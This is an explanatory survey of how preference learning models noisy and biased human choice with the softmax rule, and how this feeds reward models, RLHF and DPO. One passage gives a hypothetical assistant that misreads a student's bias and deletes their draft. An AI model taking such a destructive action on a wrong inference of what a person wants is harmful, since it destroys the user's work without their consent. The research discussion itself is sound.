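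The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. They jointly estimated β, short-sightedness, a tendency to repeat moves, and the rate of lapses in which the model picks at random. β accounts for errors that depend on the stakes, and the lapse rate accounts for those that don't. The researchers' prior put about two-thirds of its probability on values of β above 20, with utility measured in units of ten tokens. At β = 20, a model that gives weight only to its own payoff picks a move worth one token more than the alternative at odds of about 7 to 1.

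In the preference tests, taken together, all three models valued a partner's money about as much as their own. In the games, they gave it almost no weight. The gap persisted in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation. A learner that took the utilities from the tests as given and used the games to estimate only β would probably conclude that the models were careless, when they were consistently pursuing their own payoff.

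The fits carried over better between games. Abels and colleagues gave the models 23 sets of priorities to follow, such as caring only about the environment. They then used the preferences and the β fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting either. In most cases this predicted the chosen move at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. This is some evidence that β carries over between games, but the preferences were carried over with it, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The fitted preferences also varied between games. When the models were told to care only about the environment, perfect obedience would have given it a weight of 1. The fitted weight averaged 0.99 in the game about averting a loss but 0.42 in the one about a shared resource.

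### High β, odd beliefs

A chooser with a high β can still hold absurd beliefs. In the study of insurance claims and urns, Helzner gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet two to four options at a time and recorded 300 choices in each condition. The starting assumption for β was a prior with a median of about 20 for the claims and 33 for the urns, on a utility scale from 0 to 1. Helzner chose these priors so that a simulated chooser would pick the best option a little over three-quarters of the time.

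Each language model first wrote an assessment of every item. A program turned the text into 32 numbers, and the fitted model estimated the chooser's beliefs from them. With only 30 claims and 30 bets, the fitted beliefs could take almost any pattern, constrained only by the prior. A high β in this study therefore means that the choices agree with some set of beliefs and utilities, but the beliefs need not be sensible. Helzner likewise says that β doesn't show how rational a model is in general.

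None of these three studies of language models tests whether the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added or removed, because each study's formula assumes they do. Two of the studies have data that could be used to test this. Helzner's menus vary in size, and the game by Guiomar and colleagues randomly removes options by blocking buttons.

### From agreement rates to β

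Many evaluations of language models report only how often a model agrees with experts. If the experts always pick the better of two options, the agreement rate q is the probability that the model picks the better one, and the formula for calibrating β gives β × gap = log(q/(1 − q)).

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In log-odds, these rates are 0.41 and 1.2. If the difference in value between the proposals is as large for the model as for people, the model's β is about a third of theirs. With only 92 pairs, though, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so its log-odds could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85.

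The conversion also treats every pair as having the same gap. An agreement rate of 60% could come from a chooser who is slightly better than chance on every pair, because β is low or the gaps are all small. It could also come from one who guesses on four pairs in five and is always right on the fifth.

These figures depend on the errors in the labels. If the labels come from experts who err independently and as often as the people in the comparison, 77% agreement means that each person is right 87% of the time, because two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. The figure for people would then rise from 1.2 to 1.9. The best model would be right 64% of the time, and its figure would rise from 0.41 to 0.56. If instead the experts and the other people share a mistaken taste, the agreement rate overstates how well people judge, and the figure calculated from it measures conformity.

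### Options the chooser can't compare

Under the softmax rule, if someone picks each of two options half the time, either the options are equally good or β is zero. But the person may instead be unable to compare them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will look boundedly rational, because they may choose at random and reverse themselves the next time. Their example is an employee deciding on a refund, where each outcome involves both an amount of money and whether the decision follows company policy. The employee may have no rate for trading one against the other.

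Someone who picks each of two options half the time may find them equally good or may be unable to compare them. A small improvement to one option can reveal which. Suppose someone picks a funny draft and an accurate draft equally often. An editor then fixes a typo in the funny draft, and the person prefers the corrected version to the original 90% of the time. If they found the two original drafts equally good, they should also prefer the corrected funny draft to the accurate one 90% of the time. If they can't compare humour with accuracy, fixing the typo won't help them do so, and they may still pick each half the time.

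No set of utilities fits the second pattern. The two even splits imply that both versions of the funny draft have the same utility as the accurate one, and therefore as each other, which contradicts the 90%. A learner that fits softmax to equal numbers of all three comparisons will predict that the corrected version beats the original 76% of the time, instead of 90%, and beats the accurate draft 64% of the time, instead of 50%. Changing β doesn't help, because it only rescales the gaps between utilities. Helzner notes that theories of choice allowing incomparable options fall outside the softmax framework.

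A learner could let people answer "equally good" or "I can't compare these", but a single button for ties would merge the two answers, which call for different behaviour. If two drafts are equally good, any small advantage, such as being quicker to read aloud, is a reason to choose one. If the chooser can't compare them, a small advantage doesn't settle which to choose, but a learner that has fitted utilities to the picks will treat it as decisive.

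## What if the errors are systematic and not random?

Many human errors repeatedly go in the same direction. People who mark essays in a hurry may keep mistaking length for thoroughness, and so favour the longer essay even when the shorter one is better. More of these choices only make a learner more confident in the wrong conclusion, as also happens when people habitually pick whichever answer appears first.

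If a bias makes the chooser pick the worse of two drafts 75% of the time, no positive β will lead the learner to rank them correctly. The fitted gap is ln 3 divided by β, in favour of the worse draft, which gives 1.1 at β = 1, 0.37 at β = 3 and 5.5 at β = 0.2. A learner who suspects carelessness and lowers β therefore concludes that the worse draft is better by even more. If the learner starts undecided, the prior can pull the estimate towards zero but not past it. After 25 picks for a draft and 75 against it, the odds that it is better by d rather than worse by d are exp(−50βd), which is below 1 for every positive β. A negative β would reverse the ranking, but it would also reverse every comparison the chooser got right.

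Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep writing it and still misses the deadline. The softmax rule has no term for an optimistic forecast, so it can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that knows people underestimate how long tasks take can correct for this, but assuming the wrong bias may be no better than assuming none. For example, if the learner decides that the student overvalues immediate pleasures, it may infer that they enjoy writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that they could write it again.

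### Why behaviour can't separate values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour by itself doesn't show which errors are biases.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that behaviour is the joint product of a person's values and a decision procedure, which turns values into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Someone who always picks the short draft may like brevity and choose well, hate brevity and choose as badly as possible, or have no preference and pick short drafts out of habit. Watching for longer can't show which explanation is right, because they assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

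The softmax rule contains a simple case of this, since reversing the signs of both β and the utilities leaves every choice probability unchanged. A learner who assumes that β is positive is assuming that people pursue what they value. That assumption is sensible, but the learner can't infer it from people's choices.

The second premise is that any values fit any behaviour, given a suitable decision procedure. This is true because one possible procedure ignores values and always produces the observed behaviour. So if a learner makes no further assumptions, then whatever it does, there are values for which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible course of action could lose.

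Scientists face a similar problem, since many theories fit any set of data, and they usually deal with it by preferring simple theories. The third premise is that simplicity doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the values and the procedure. Three absurd explanations come out almost as short as any explanation can be:

- the person values nothing and acts from habit
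- the person values doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action they value most at that moment
- the person values avoiding exactly what they do, and always takes the action they value least.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No other explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour. Reversing both the values and the procedure in the true explanation also gives another explanation, with a program of nearly the same length.

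The final premise, that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the true explanation would have to specify a lot, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

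This premise can be disputed, because the true explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The absurd explanations would then have to contain it, which would make them slightly longer. The argument also seems to prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions. Someone could always replace these with a list of everything that happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

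But this reply gives the truth only a small advantage. Each extra bit of program length usually halves the probability, so a mirror image five bits longer is still 1/32 as probable as the truth. Switching to another programming language could change the lengths by more than five bits. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that penalizing running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

A better reply is that people work out what others want every day, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call "normative assumptions", and that a learner needs some of them too. How many it needs is unclear. Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic case in which people label a few examples of biases, and the learner can then make sense of everything humans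 have written about preferences. In his pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate. The moral preference for purity, for example, reuses part of the emotion of disgust. Sammy Martin, in a comment on the post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since a bias may affect one more than the other. That would still require an assumption about which of the two is closer to people's values.

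Looking inside the decision procedure might also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. She calls in both cases, but for different reasons. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see which calculation she used, provided that the variable called "probability of winning" really meant that. This is harder with a human brain because its variables aren't labelled.

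### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the decision procedure from behaviour, adding assumptions to get around the impossibility result. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, gave in to nearby temptations, or planned around such temptations. Each type had a version without noise and a version that chose by applying a softmax rule to its own, possibly distorted, estimates.

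The learner was a neural network that imitated planning. In one method, it trained on 7,000 tasks with known rewards to learn how the demonstrator planned, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 new tasks. The other method worked without any known rewards. The network began as a nearly perfect planner, and training then adjusted its planning and the estimated rewards together. Both methods assumed that a demonstrator planned the same way in every task.

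Each method's score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards. This table averages the scores over the six types of demonstrator.

| What the learner does | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choice (network) | 87% | 47% |
| Assumes softmax choice (network) | 75% | 85% |
| Learns the procedure, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
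| Learns the procedure, no rewards known | 87% | 86% |
| Assumes perfect choice (exact planner) | 96% | 48% |

Averaged over all the demonstrators, learning the procedure gave 90% or 86%, compared with 80% for assuming softmax and 67% for assuming perfect choice. But the network was a poor substitute for exact planning. When the demonstrator was perfect, the exact planner reached 98% and the learning methods about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning the biases.

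The exact planner in the last row wrongly assumed that biased demonstrators were perfect, but it still beat both learning methods on every biased type that had no noise. Noise hurt its performance much more than the biases did. Shah and colleagues suggest that biased demonstrators often reached the best square anyway, and a learner that knows where this square is can do nearly as well as possible. These biases were therefore fairly harmless in these tasks.

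The starting assumption mattered a great deal, because the network's score fell to about zero when it didn't begin as a nearly perfect planner and was given none of the rewards, as one would expect from the impossibility result. The assumption that people plan the same way everywhere is also strong, because they may use different shortcuts for different tasks. The experiments had no human participants, and few people could supply 8,000 demonstrations.

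### Biases that reveal values

A bias can be useful to a learner who understands it. Chan and colleagues extended this idea from softmax choosers to systematic errors. In their example, a driver wants to keep up speed and merge between two slower cars. A driver who plans well ahead merges however much they care about speed, so the learner can't tell from their behaviour how much they care. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed leaves the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges.

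The researchers simulated drivers with four possible levels of concern for speed, so guessing would give the true level a probability of 25%. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, and the learner was given that number, the learner's typical probability for the true level stayed at 25%. It rose to 44% when the driver planned five steps ahead and 50% when the driver planned three.

Chan and colleagues also tested eight departures from perfect rationality, including softmax noise, in small random decision problems. At their most helpful strengths, seven of them made the values easier to infer from 30 observed steps than perfect rationality did. The eighth, a distorted perception of gains and losses, did not. Many other settings made inference worse. The learner also knew the exact type and strength of the bias, which nobody knows for a real person.

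The researchers then had the learner assume a softmax chooser with β = 10, whatever the real bias was. This assumption harmed the learner's inferences far more than the biases themselves did, and could make them worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they haven't noticed a distant one. The softmax learner assumes they considered both, and infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

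The damage looks worse here than in the study by Shah and colleagues, partly because the scores differ. Chan and colleagues scored the probability the learner gave to the true values, which falls sharply when the learner is confidently wrong. In Shah and colleagues' larger grids, the learner could be wrong about most of the rewards and still score well if it found the best square.

A learner with an approximate model of the person's bias often did better than one that assumed softmax choice. In many cases it needed to know only the type of bias, not its strength. It did better even when it modelled the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a fixed planning horizon when the person actually discounted the future steadily. But it needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

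### How accurate must the model be?

No model of people will be exact, and small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this and gives a condition under which it can't happen.

In their bad case, a person chooses from a continuous range by setting a slider between 0 and 1, and a value parameter θ determines which end they prefer. The learner assumes softmax, and the person follows it, except that when θ is close to 0 they greatly overrate a sliver of the range next to 1. The sliver can be so narrow that this hardly changes their overall choice probabilities. But if the learner sees only one choice and it lies in the sliver, the learner infers that θ is about 1 when it is about 0.

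Hong and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any observed set of picks, however small the permitted difference between the person and the model, and that the squared error in θ can always exceed half of its largest possible value. The picks are the "most likely" ones in the sense that the person is more likely to hit a point in the sliver than any comparable point outside it, but the sliver is so narrow that they would rarely hit it. The construction therefore needs the person's quirk to fall exactly where the observed picks are, and those picks to be unrepresentative of the person's usual choices.

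The reassuring result is a bound on the average squared error:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's at the true θ, the same measure used earlier for the effort of thinking. Halving D halves the bound. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. It then has at most one peak, and no flat stretches where very different values of θ fit almost equally well. In the paper's example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate gets even better.

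Hong and colleagues require this of both the person and the model, but with unlimited picks it is enough for the model to meet this condition. Let S(θ) be the average of minus the log of the probability the model gives each pick. The learner chooses the θ that minimises S. Because S curves upwards by at least c, its value at the true θ exceeds the minimum by at least c/2 times the squared error. At the true θ, S equals D plus the entropy of the person's picks, which measures how unpredictable they are. No θ can bring S below that entropy, so the excess is at most D. Therefore c/2 times the squared error is at most D, which is the bound.

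For a softmax choice between two options with utility gap θ, the curvature is β²q(1 − q), the Fisher information from earlier. It shrinks as the choice becomes more one-sided, so c depends on the largest gap the learner considers possible. At β = 1, the multiplier 2/c is about 44 if gaps can be as large as 3, and about 44,000 if they can be as large as 10.

When the model of the chooser is badly wrong, the bound allows the inferred values to be badly wrong too. For example, if the true gap is 1 and the chooser picks the worse draft 75% of the time, a learner who assumes softmax with β = 1 infers a gap of −1.1, so the squared error is 4.4. D is 0.50, and the bound over the range from −1.1 to 1 is 5.3.

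The condition can also fail for sensible people. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up from the centre is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone move up is evidence for both low and high values of θ, so the curve has two peaks. This can easily happen when people plan, because the value of a move depends on the best outcome it leads to, and which outcome is best may change with θ.

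The researchers tested the relationship in three simulated grids and a game about landing a spacecraft. In the grids, the simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated the risk of slipping. In the game, the simulated players misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. The error in the inferred values grew with the divergence, with no sudden jumps.

They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways because they didn't allow properly for gravity. A program learned to imitate these players, and the researchers then moved the learner's model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. As they did, the learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily. This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, and the model was moved directly towards the right answer,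 which researchers modelling real people don't know. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who trusts the bound when its condition fails could make catastrophic errors without noticing.

### Lowering β for suspect choices

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* takes a more practical approach, which is to keep the softmax formula but give each choice its own β. An AI judge estimates the probability D_f that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and a formula turns this into

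β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − D_f)))

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment, t was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with D_f = 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95, and one with D_f = 0.5 gets 0.05.

The researchers used questions designed to provoke 29 biases, each with one sound answer and one biased answer. They simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the sound one, and trained a language model on these choices. Before training, the model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time. Training raised this to 67.6% when β was not fixed, but lowered it to about 2% when β was fixed, at every value the researchers tried. With a fixed β, the biased answer gets the higher score, by (ln 3)/β, and training then pushes the language model to give the higher-scoring answer nearly every time.

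Separate values of β can reverse the ranking because one sound choice can then outweigh three biased ones. If sound choices have β₁ and biased ones β₂, the sound answer gets the higher fitted score whenever β₁ is more than three times β₂. In the example, β₁ is about 20 times β₂. The table shows how often the trained model gave the sound answer as the share of biased choices grew.

| Biased choices per sound choice | Fixed β | β set by the judge |
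|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

The information that corrects the bias comes from outside the choices. Part of it is the judge's own knowledge of cognitive biases. The researchers also gave the judge 20 labelled examples of each bias, so that they could reverse its verdicts on types it consistently got backwards. They then chose the values of t and k that best separated sound answers from biased ones on questions whose answers they knew.

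In a test on a smaller set of questions, varying β helped only when the judge scored the chosen answer. The trained model was then right 55% of the time. When the judge scored only how likely the question was to provoke a bias, the model was right 9% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β. Scoring only the question gives the sound and biased choices on it the same β, so the model still learns whichever choice is more common.

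The gains also depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The comparisons were only with fixed or random values of β, so they don't show whether the simulated human choices added anything to the judge's verdicts. Training another model on those verdicts alone would have tested this.

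Real annotators may also have good reasons for a choice that looks biased. The researchers acknowledge that an AI judge risks being paternalistic when it discounts what people say they prefer. They reply that they discount preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defense fits their test questions, which had a sound answer, better than it fits matters of taste.

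### Is there one utility to find?

Each of these methods assumes that the chooser has a true utility that biases distort. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions this assumption and argues that people often construct a preference only when they have to choose, out of several values with no fixed rate of exchange. Its example is someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

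Suppose this person leans towards staying after reading about elections and towards leaving after reading about rents. A bias is a departure from a correct answer, and there may be no correct answer here, so a learner could be wrong to call the influence of the reading a bias. This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, in which the true values exist but behaviour doesn't reveal them. The authors conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation. They propose models in which people judge the options by each value separately, weigh the values against each other as far as they can, and leave some pairs of options unranked.

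A defender of softmax can reply that an approximation is often good enough. A full list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance about a new choice, whereas a utility function is compact and covers new cases. The paper grants this, and accepts learning from rewards in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. Deciding which of two summaries is clearer is probably such a task, but deciding whether to emigrate may not be.

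The defender can also borrow the paper's suggestion for dealing with biases, resource rationality, which treats apparent mistakes as a sensible use of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. According to the paper, this approach might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It does count against the mirror image, since a shortage of time doesn't explain why someone would carefully pick the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this idea, in which biases would have been sensible in the environments where humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely hard to apply, and objected that it equates human goals with evolution's. Resource rationality also doesn't help with the emigrant, who might have no rate of exchange between freedom and security even with unlimited time to think.

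## How is the model used to train language models?

A newly built language model imitates text of every quality, so developers use people's choices between answers to train it to give good ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train the model on high-quality example answers to get a starting model. The starting model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and annotators pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers from these picks. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

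The softmax rule comes in when developers fit the reward model. Write r(y) for the score of answer y to a given prompt. The loss for each comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Here σ of the gap is the Bradley–Terry probability of the pick, so minimising the total loss is the same as maximising the likelihood. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores it 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. Only gaps between answers to the same prompt affect the loss, so the scores can't show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another.

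### The trained model is a softmax chooser too

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. The last stage tries to maximise

Σ π(y)r(y) − τ D(π, π₀)

where D is the divergence used earlier for the effort of thinking and τ sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues call this coefficient β, as many papers do. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, call it τ, which keeps it apart from the annotators' β.

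Ortega and Braun's chooser faced the same problem, with habit in place of the starting model and 1/β in place of τ, so the earlier derivation also gives the ideal result here:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y)exp(r(y)/τ) over all possible answers. The ideal trained model is therefore a softmax over answers, weighted by the starting model.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 10% of the time and answer B 90% of the time, and annotators pick A over B 80% of the time. The fitted gap is log 4, so training multiplies the odds of A by 4 to the power 1/τ.

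| τ | Odds of A multiplied by | Trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 64% |
| 0.1 | about 1 million | over 99.99% |

If the starting model gave both answers equally often, then at τ = 1 the trained model would give A 80% of the time, matching the annotators' error rate. With a smaller τ, it would choose A more consistently than the annotators did.

Because of the weighting by π₀, training can only promote answers the starting model already gives. At τ = 0.1, an answer with a starting probability of one in a million needs a reward only about 1.4 above the rest to reach an even chance, but finding that answer would take about a million samples. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves for a simple class of models that the number of answers any training method must sample grows with the largest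 factor by which ideal training would raise any answer's probability.

The exponential also magnifies mistakes in the reward model. At τ = 0.1, overrating a bad answer by 1 multiplies its weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A reward model can be accurate on average over the starting model's answers and still produce a bad language model, because training favours the answers with the highest scores, including those scored highly by mistake. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in a simplified setting where the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in the data. Lowering τ concentrates the model on better answers but also increases the harm from errors in the reward, so only a certain range of τ is safe. The range shrinks when a second imperfect reward determines which examples count most in the fitting.

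### Two numbers called β

The loss has no β in it, so the fitted gap r(y) − r(z) comes out as β(U(y) − U(z)), where β is the annotators' inverse temperature. Training then divides this gap by τ, and the trained model's odds are

π(y)/π(z) = π₀(y)/π₀(z) × exp((β/τ)(U(y) − U(z)))

The finished model depends on β and τ only through the ratio β/τ, so doubling the annotators' reliability, β, has the same effect as halving the penalty, τ. Developers gain nothing by dividing the fitted rewards by a guess at β, because they then have to divide τ by the same number to get the same model as before. If they choose τ by testing several values, they account for β without estimating it.

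This works only if β is the same for every prompt. Suppose annotators have a β of 2 on cooking questions and 0.5 on tax questions, and the better answer is better by 1 in both cases. At τ = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the better answer by e⁴, or about 55, for cooking, but by only e, or about 2.7, for tax. The finished model will favor the better answer much less strongly on tax questions, even though the quality gap is the same.

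A softmax model also gives some worse answers by design, whatever it has learned. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, separates these from answers that are worse because the reward model is wrong. Kang studies repeated training, in which developers collect new choices about each new model's answers. If the choices follow softmax and the best answer always leads by some minimum margin, the total loss from ranking the wrong answer first stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. After enough rounds, the remaining loss comes entirely from the randomness set by τ. Such a margin seems unlikely for essays or advice, where two answers are often almost equally good, though confusing them then does little harm.

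### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the ideal model also works in reverse. Any language model π is the ideal result for some reward, namely

r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + τ log Z

Nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z cancels from the difference. Substituting the formula into the loss gives

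loss = −log σ(τ log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − τ log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

This expression contains only probabilities that a language model can compute, so developers can skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and adjust the language model directly until the annotators' picks are as likely as possible. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the example with A and B at τ = 1, the average loss is lowest when the odds of A have risen fourfold, so DPO also arrives at 31%.

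Each comparison pulls the language model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability the model currently assigns to the rejected answer being chosen. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 2 gets a weight of 0.88, and one that it ranks correctly by 2 gets 0.12. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss without these weights, the language model degenerated. With the weights, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising text and carrying on dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

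DPO removes a stage of the procedure but keeps the softmax assumption about annotators. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and the longer procedure have the same ideal result even when the annotators don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. Errors in the softmax assumption therefore affect both methods in the same way.

### When every annotator agrees

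If the annotators always pick A over B, the best-fitting gap is infinite, as it is for any chooser who never errs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the ideal trained model then never gives B, however large a penalty τ the developers set for moving away from the starting model. The model's odds depend on the gap divided by τ, which is infinite for any τ.

Real unanimity isn't necessary, because a few annotators can agree by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, five annotators will all pick it about a third of the time. With a single annotator per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran a simulation with three possible answers and one comparison for each pair, in which one answer won both of its comparisons. DPO gave that answer every time at every value of τ they tried. If an answer never wins a comparison, its probability goes to zero. Gheshlaghi Azar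 and colleagues expect such answers to be common in real data, since most possible answers appear in few comparisons or none.

Their own remedy, called identity preference optimisation or IPO, replaces the log odds of winning with the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. In practice, it trains the model until

log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) = 1/(2τ)

as nearly as the data allow, so the target is always finite. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and annotators always pick A, IPO gives A 51% of the time at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. DPO gives it 100% of the time in all three cases. The price is that IPO no longer estimates utility, because a win rate depends on which other answers were in the comparisons. The published tests also used only a handful of abstract options, not a language model.

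Another remedy is to penalise large rewards when fitting the reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to the loss. When annotators unanimously prefer one of two answers, the fitted rewards differ by about 2.1 at λ = 0.1 and 3.9 at λ = 0.01. The difference is finite, but the developers' choice of λ determines its size, because the annotators made no errors from which to estimate it.

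Developers can also stop training early. A separate reward model often provides some unintended protection, because it usually doesn't fit the data closely enough to produce extreme scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this underfitting is why training with a separate reward model can be more robust in practice than DPO, even though both methods have the same ideal result.

### Annotators who disagree

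Suppose six people in ten prefer answer A by 0.5 and four in ten prefer answer B by 5, measured in the same units. B is better by 1.7 per person on average. Each person chooses by softmax, and the developers pool the choices without recording who made them.

| β | A's supporters pick A | B's supporters pick A | Pooled choices for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 38% | 46% |
| 1 | 62% | 0.7% | 38% |
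| 3.2 | 83% | almost never | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | almost never | 60% |

At β = 1, the pooled choices favour B, which has the higher total utility, but at β = 10 they favour A. More reliable choosers produce the worse answer because their errors were the only sign of how much each group cared. A's supporters often pick B at β = 1, which shows that their preference is weak. When β rises to 10, both groups almost always pick their favourite, so the pooled data show little more than how many people prefer each option.

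Training then exaggerates the result. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the trained model gives B about 160 times as often as A when β is 1, and A about 49 times as often as B when β is 10. In the second case, nearly everyone gets A, including the four in ten who much prefer B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". Here, the hidden context is the annotator's identity. They prove that the reward model ranks answers by average win rate, as described earlier, whenever developers compare all pairs of answers equally often. Voting theorists call this ranking Borda count. It arises because in the best fit each answer's expected number of wins equals its actual number. An answer's expected wins rise with its reward, so the answer with more wins must have the higher reward.

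Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students on low incomes. The fitted reward therefore favours leaving the grant out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss to those who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat each person's choices as free of error, as in the bottom row of the table, and prove that no method can then always rank answers by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons. But they also warn that a rule that follows average utility can give control to a few people with extreme preferences.

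Hidden context can come from differences in the judging criterion as well as differences between people. In comparisons collected by Anthropic, annotators judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted reward models to these data and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

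They then had a reward model predict a range of scores for each answer and judged it by the bottom of the range, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and bad by the other. One version lowered the rate to 13% and another to 20%. Both were about two percentage points less accurate than the standard model at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts. These rates describe scores, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them.

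Pooling can also produce choices that no set of rewards fits. If three equal groups of reliable choosers rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, their pooled choices will favor A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 2 to 1. The best-fitting rewards are all equal and predict an even split for each pair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on who answered, which pairs they saw and how the developers fitted the data, rather than a neutral "human preference".

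### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad the result can be. They scale every person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that everyone chooses by softmax with the same β. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. The key quantity is

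c(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

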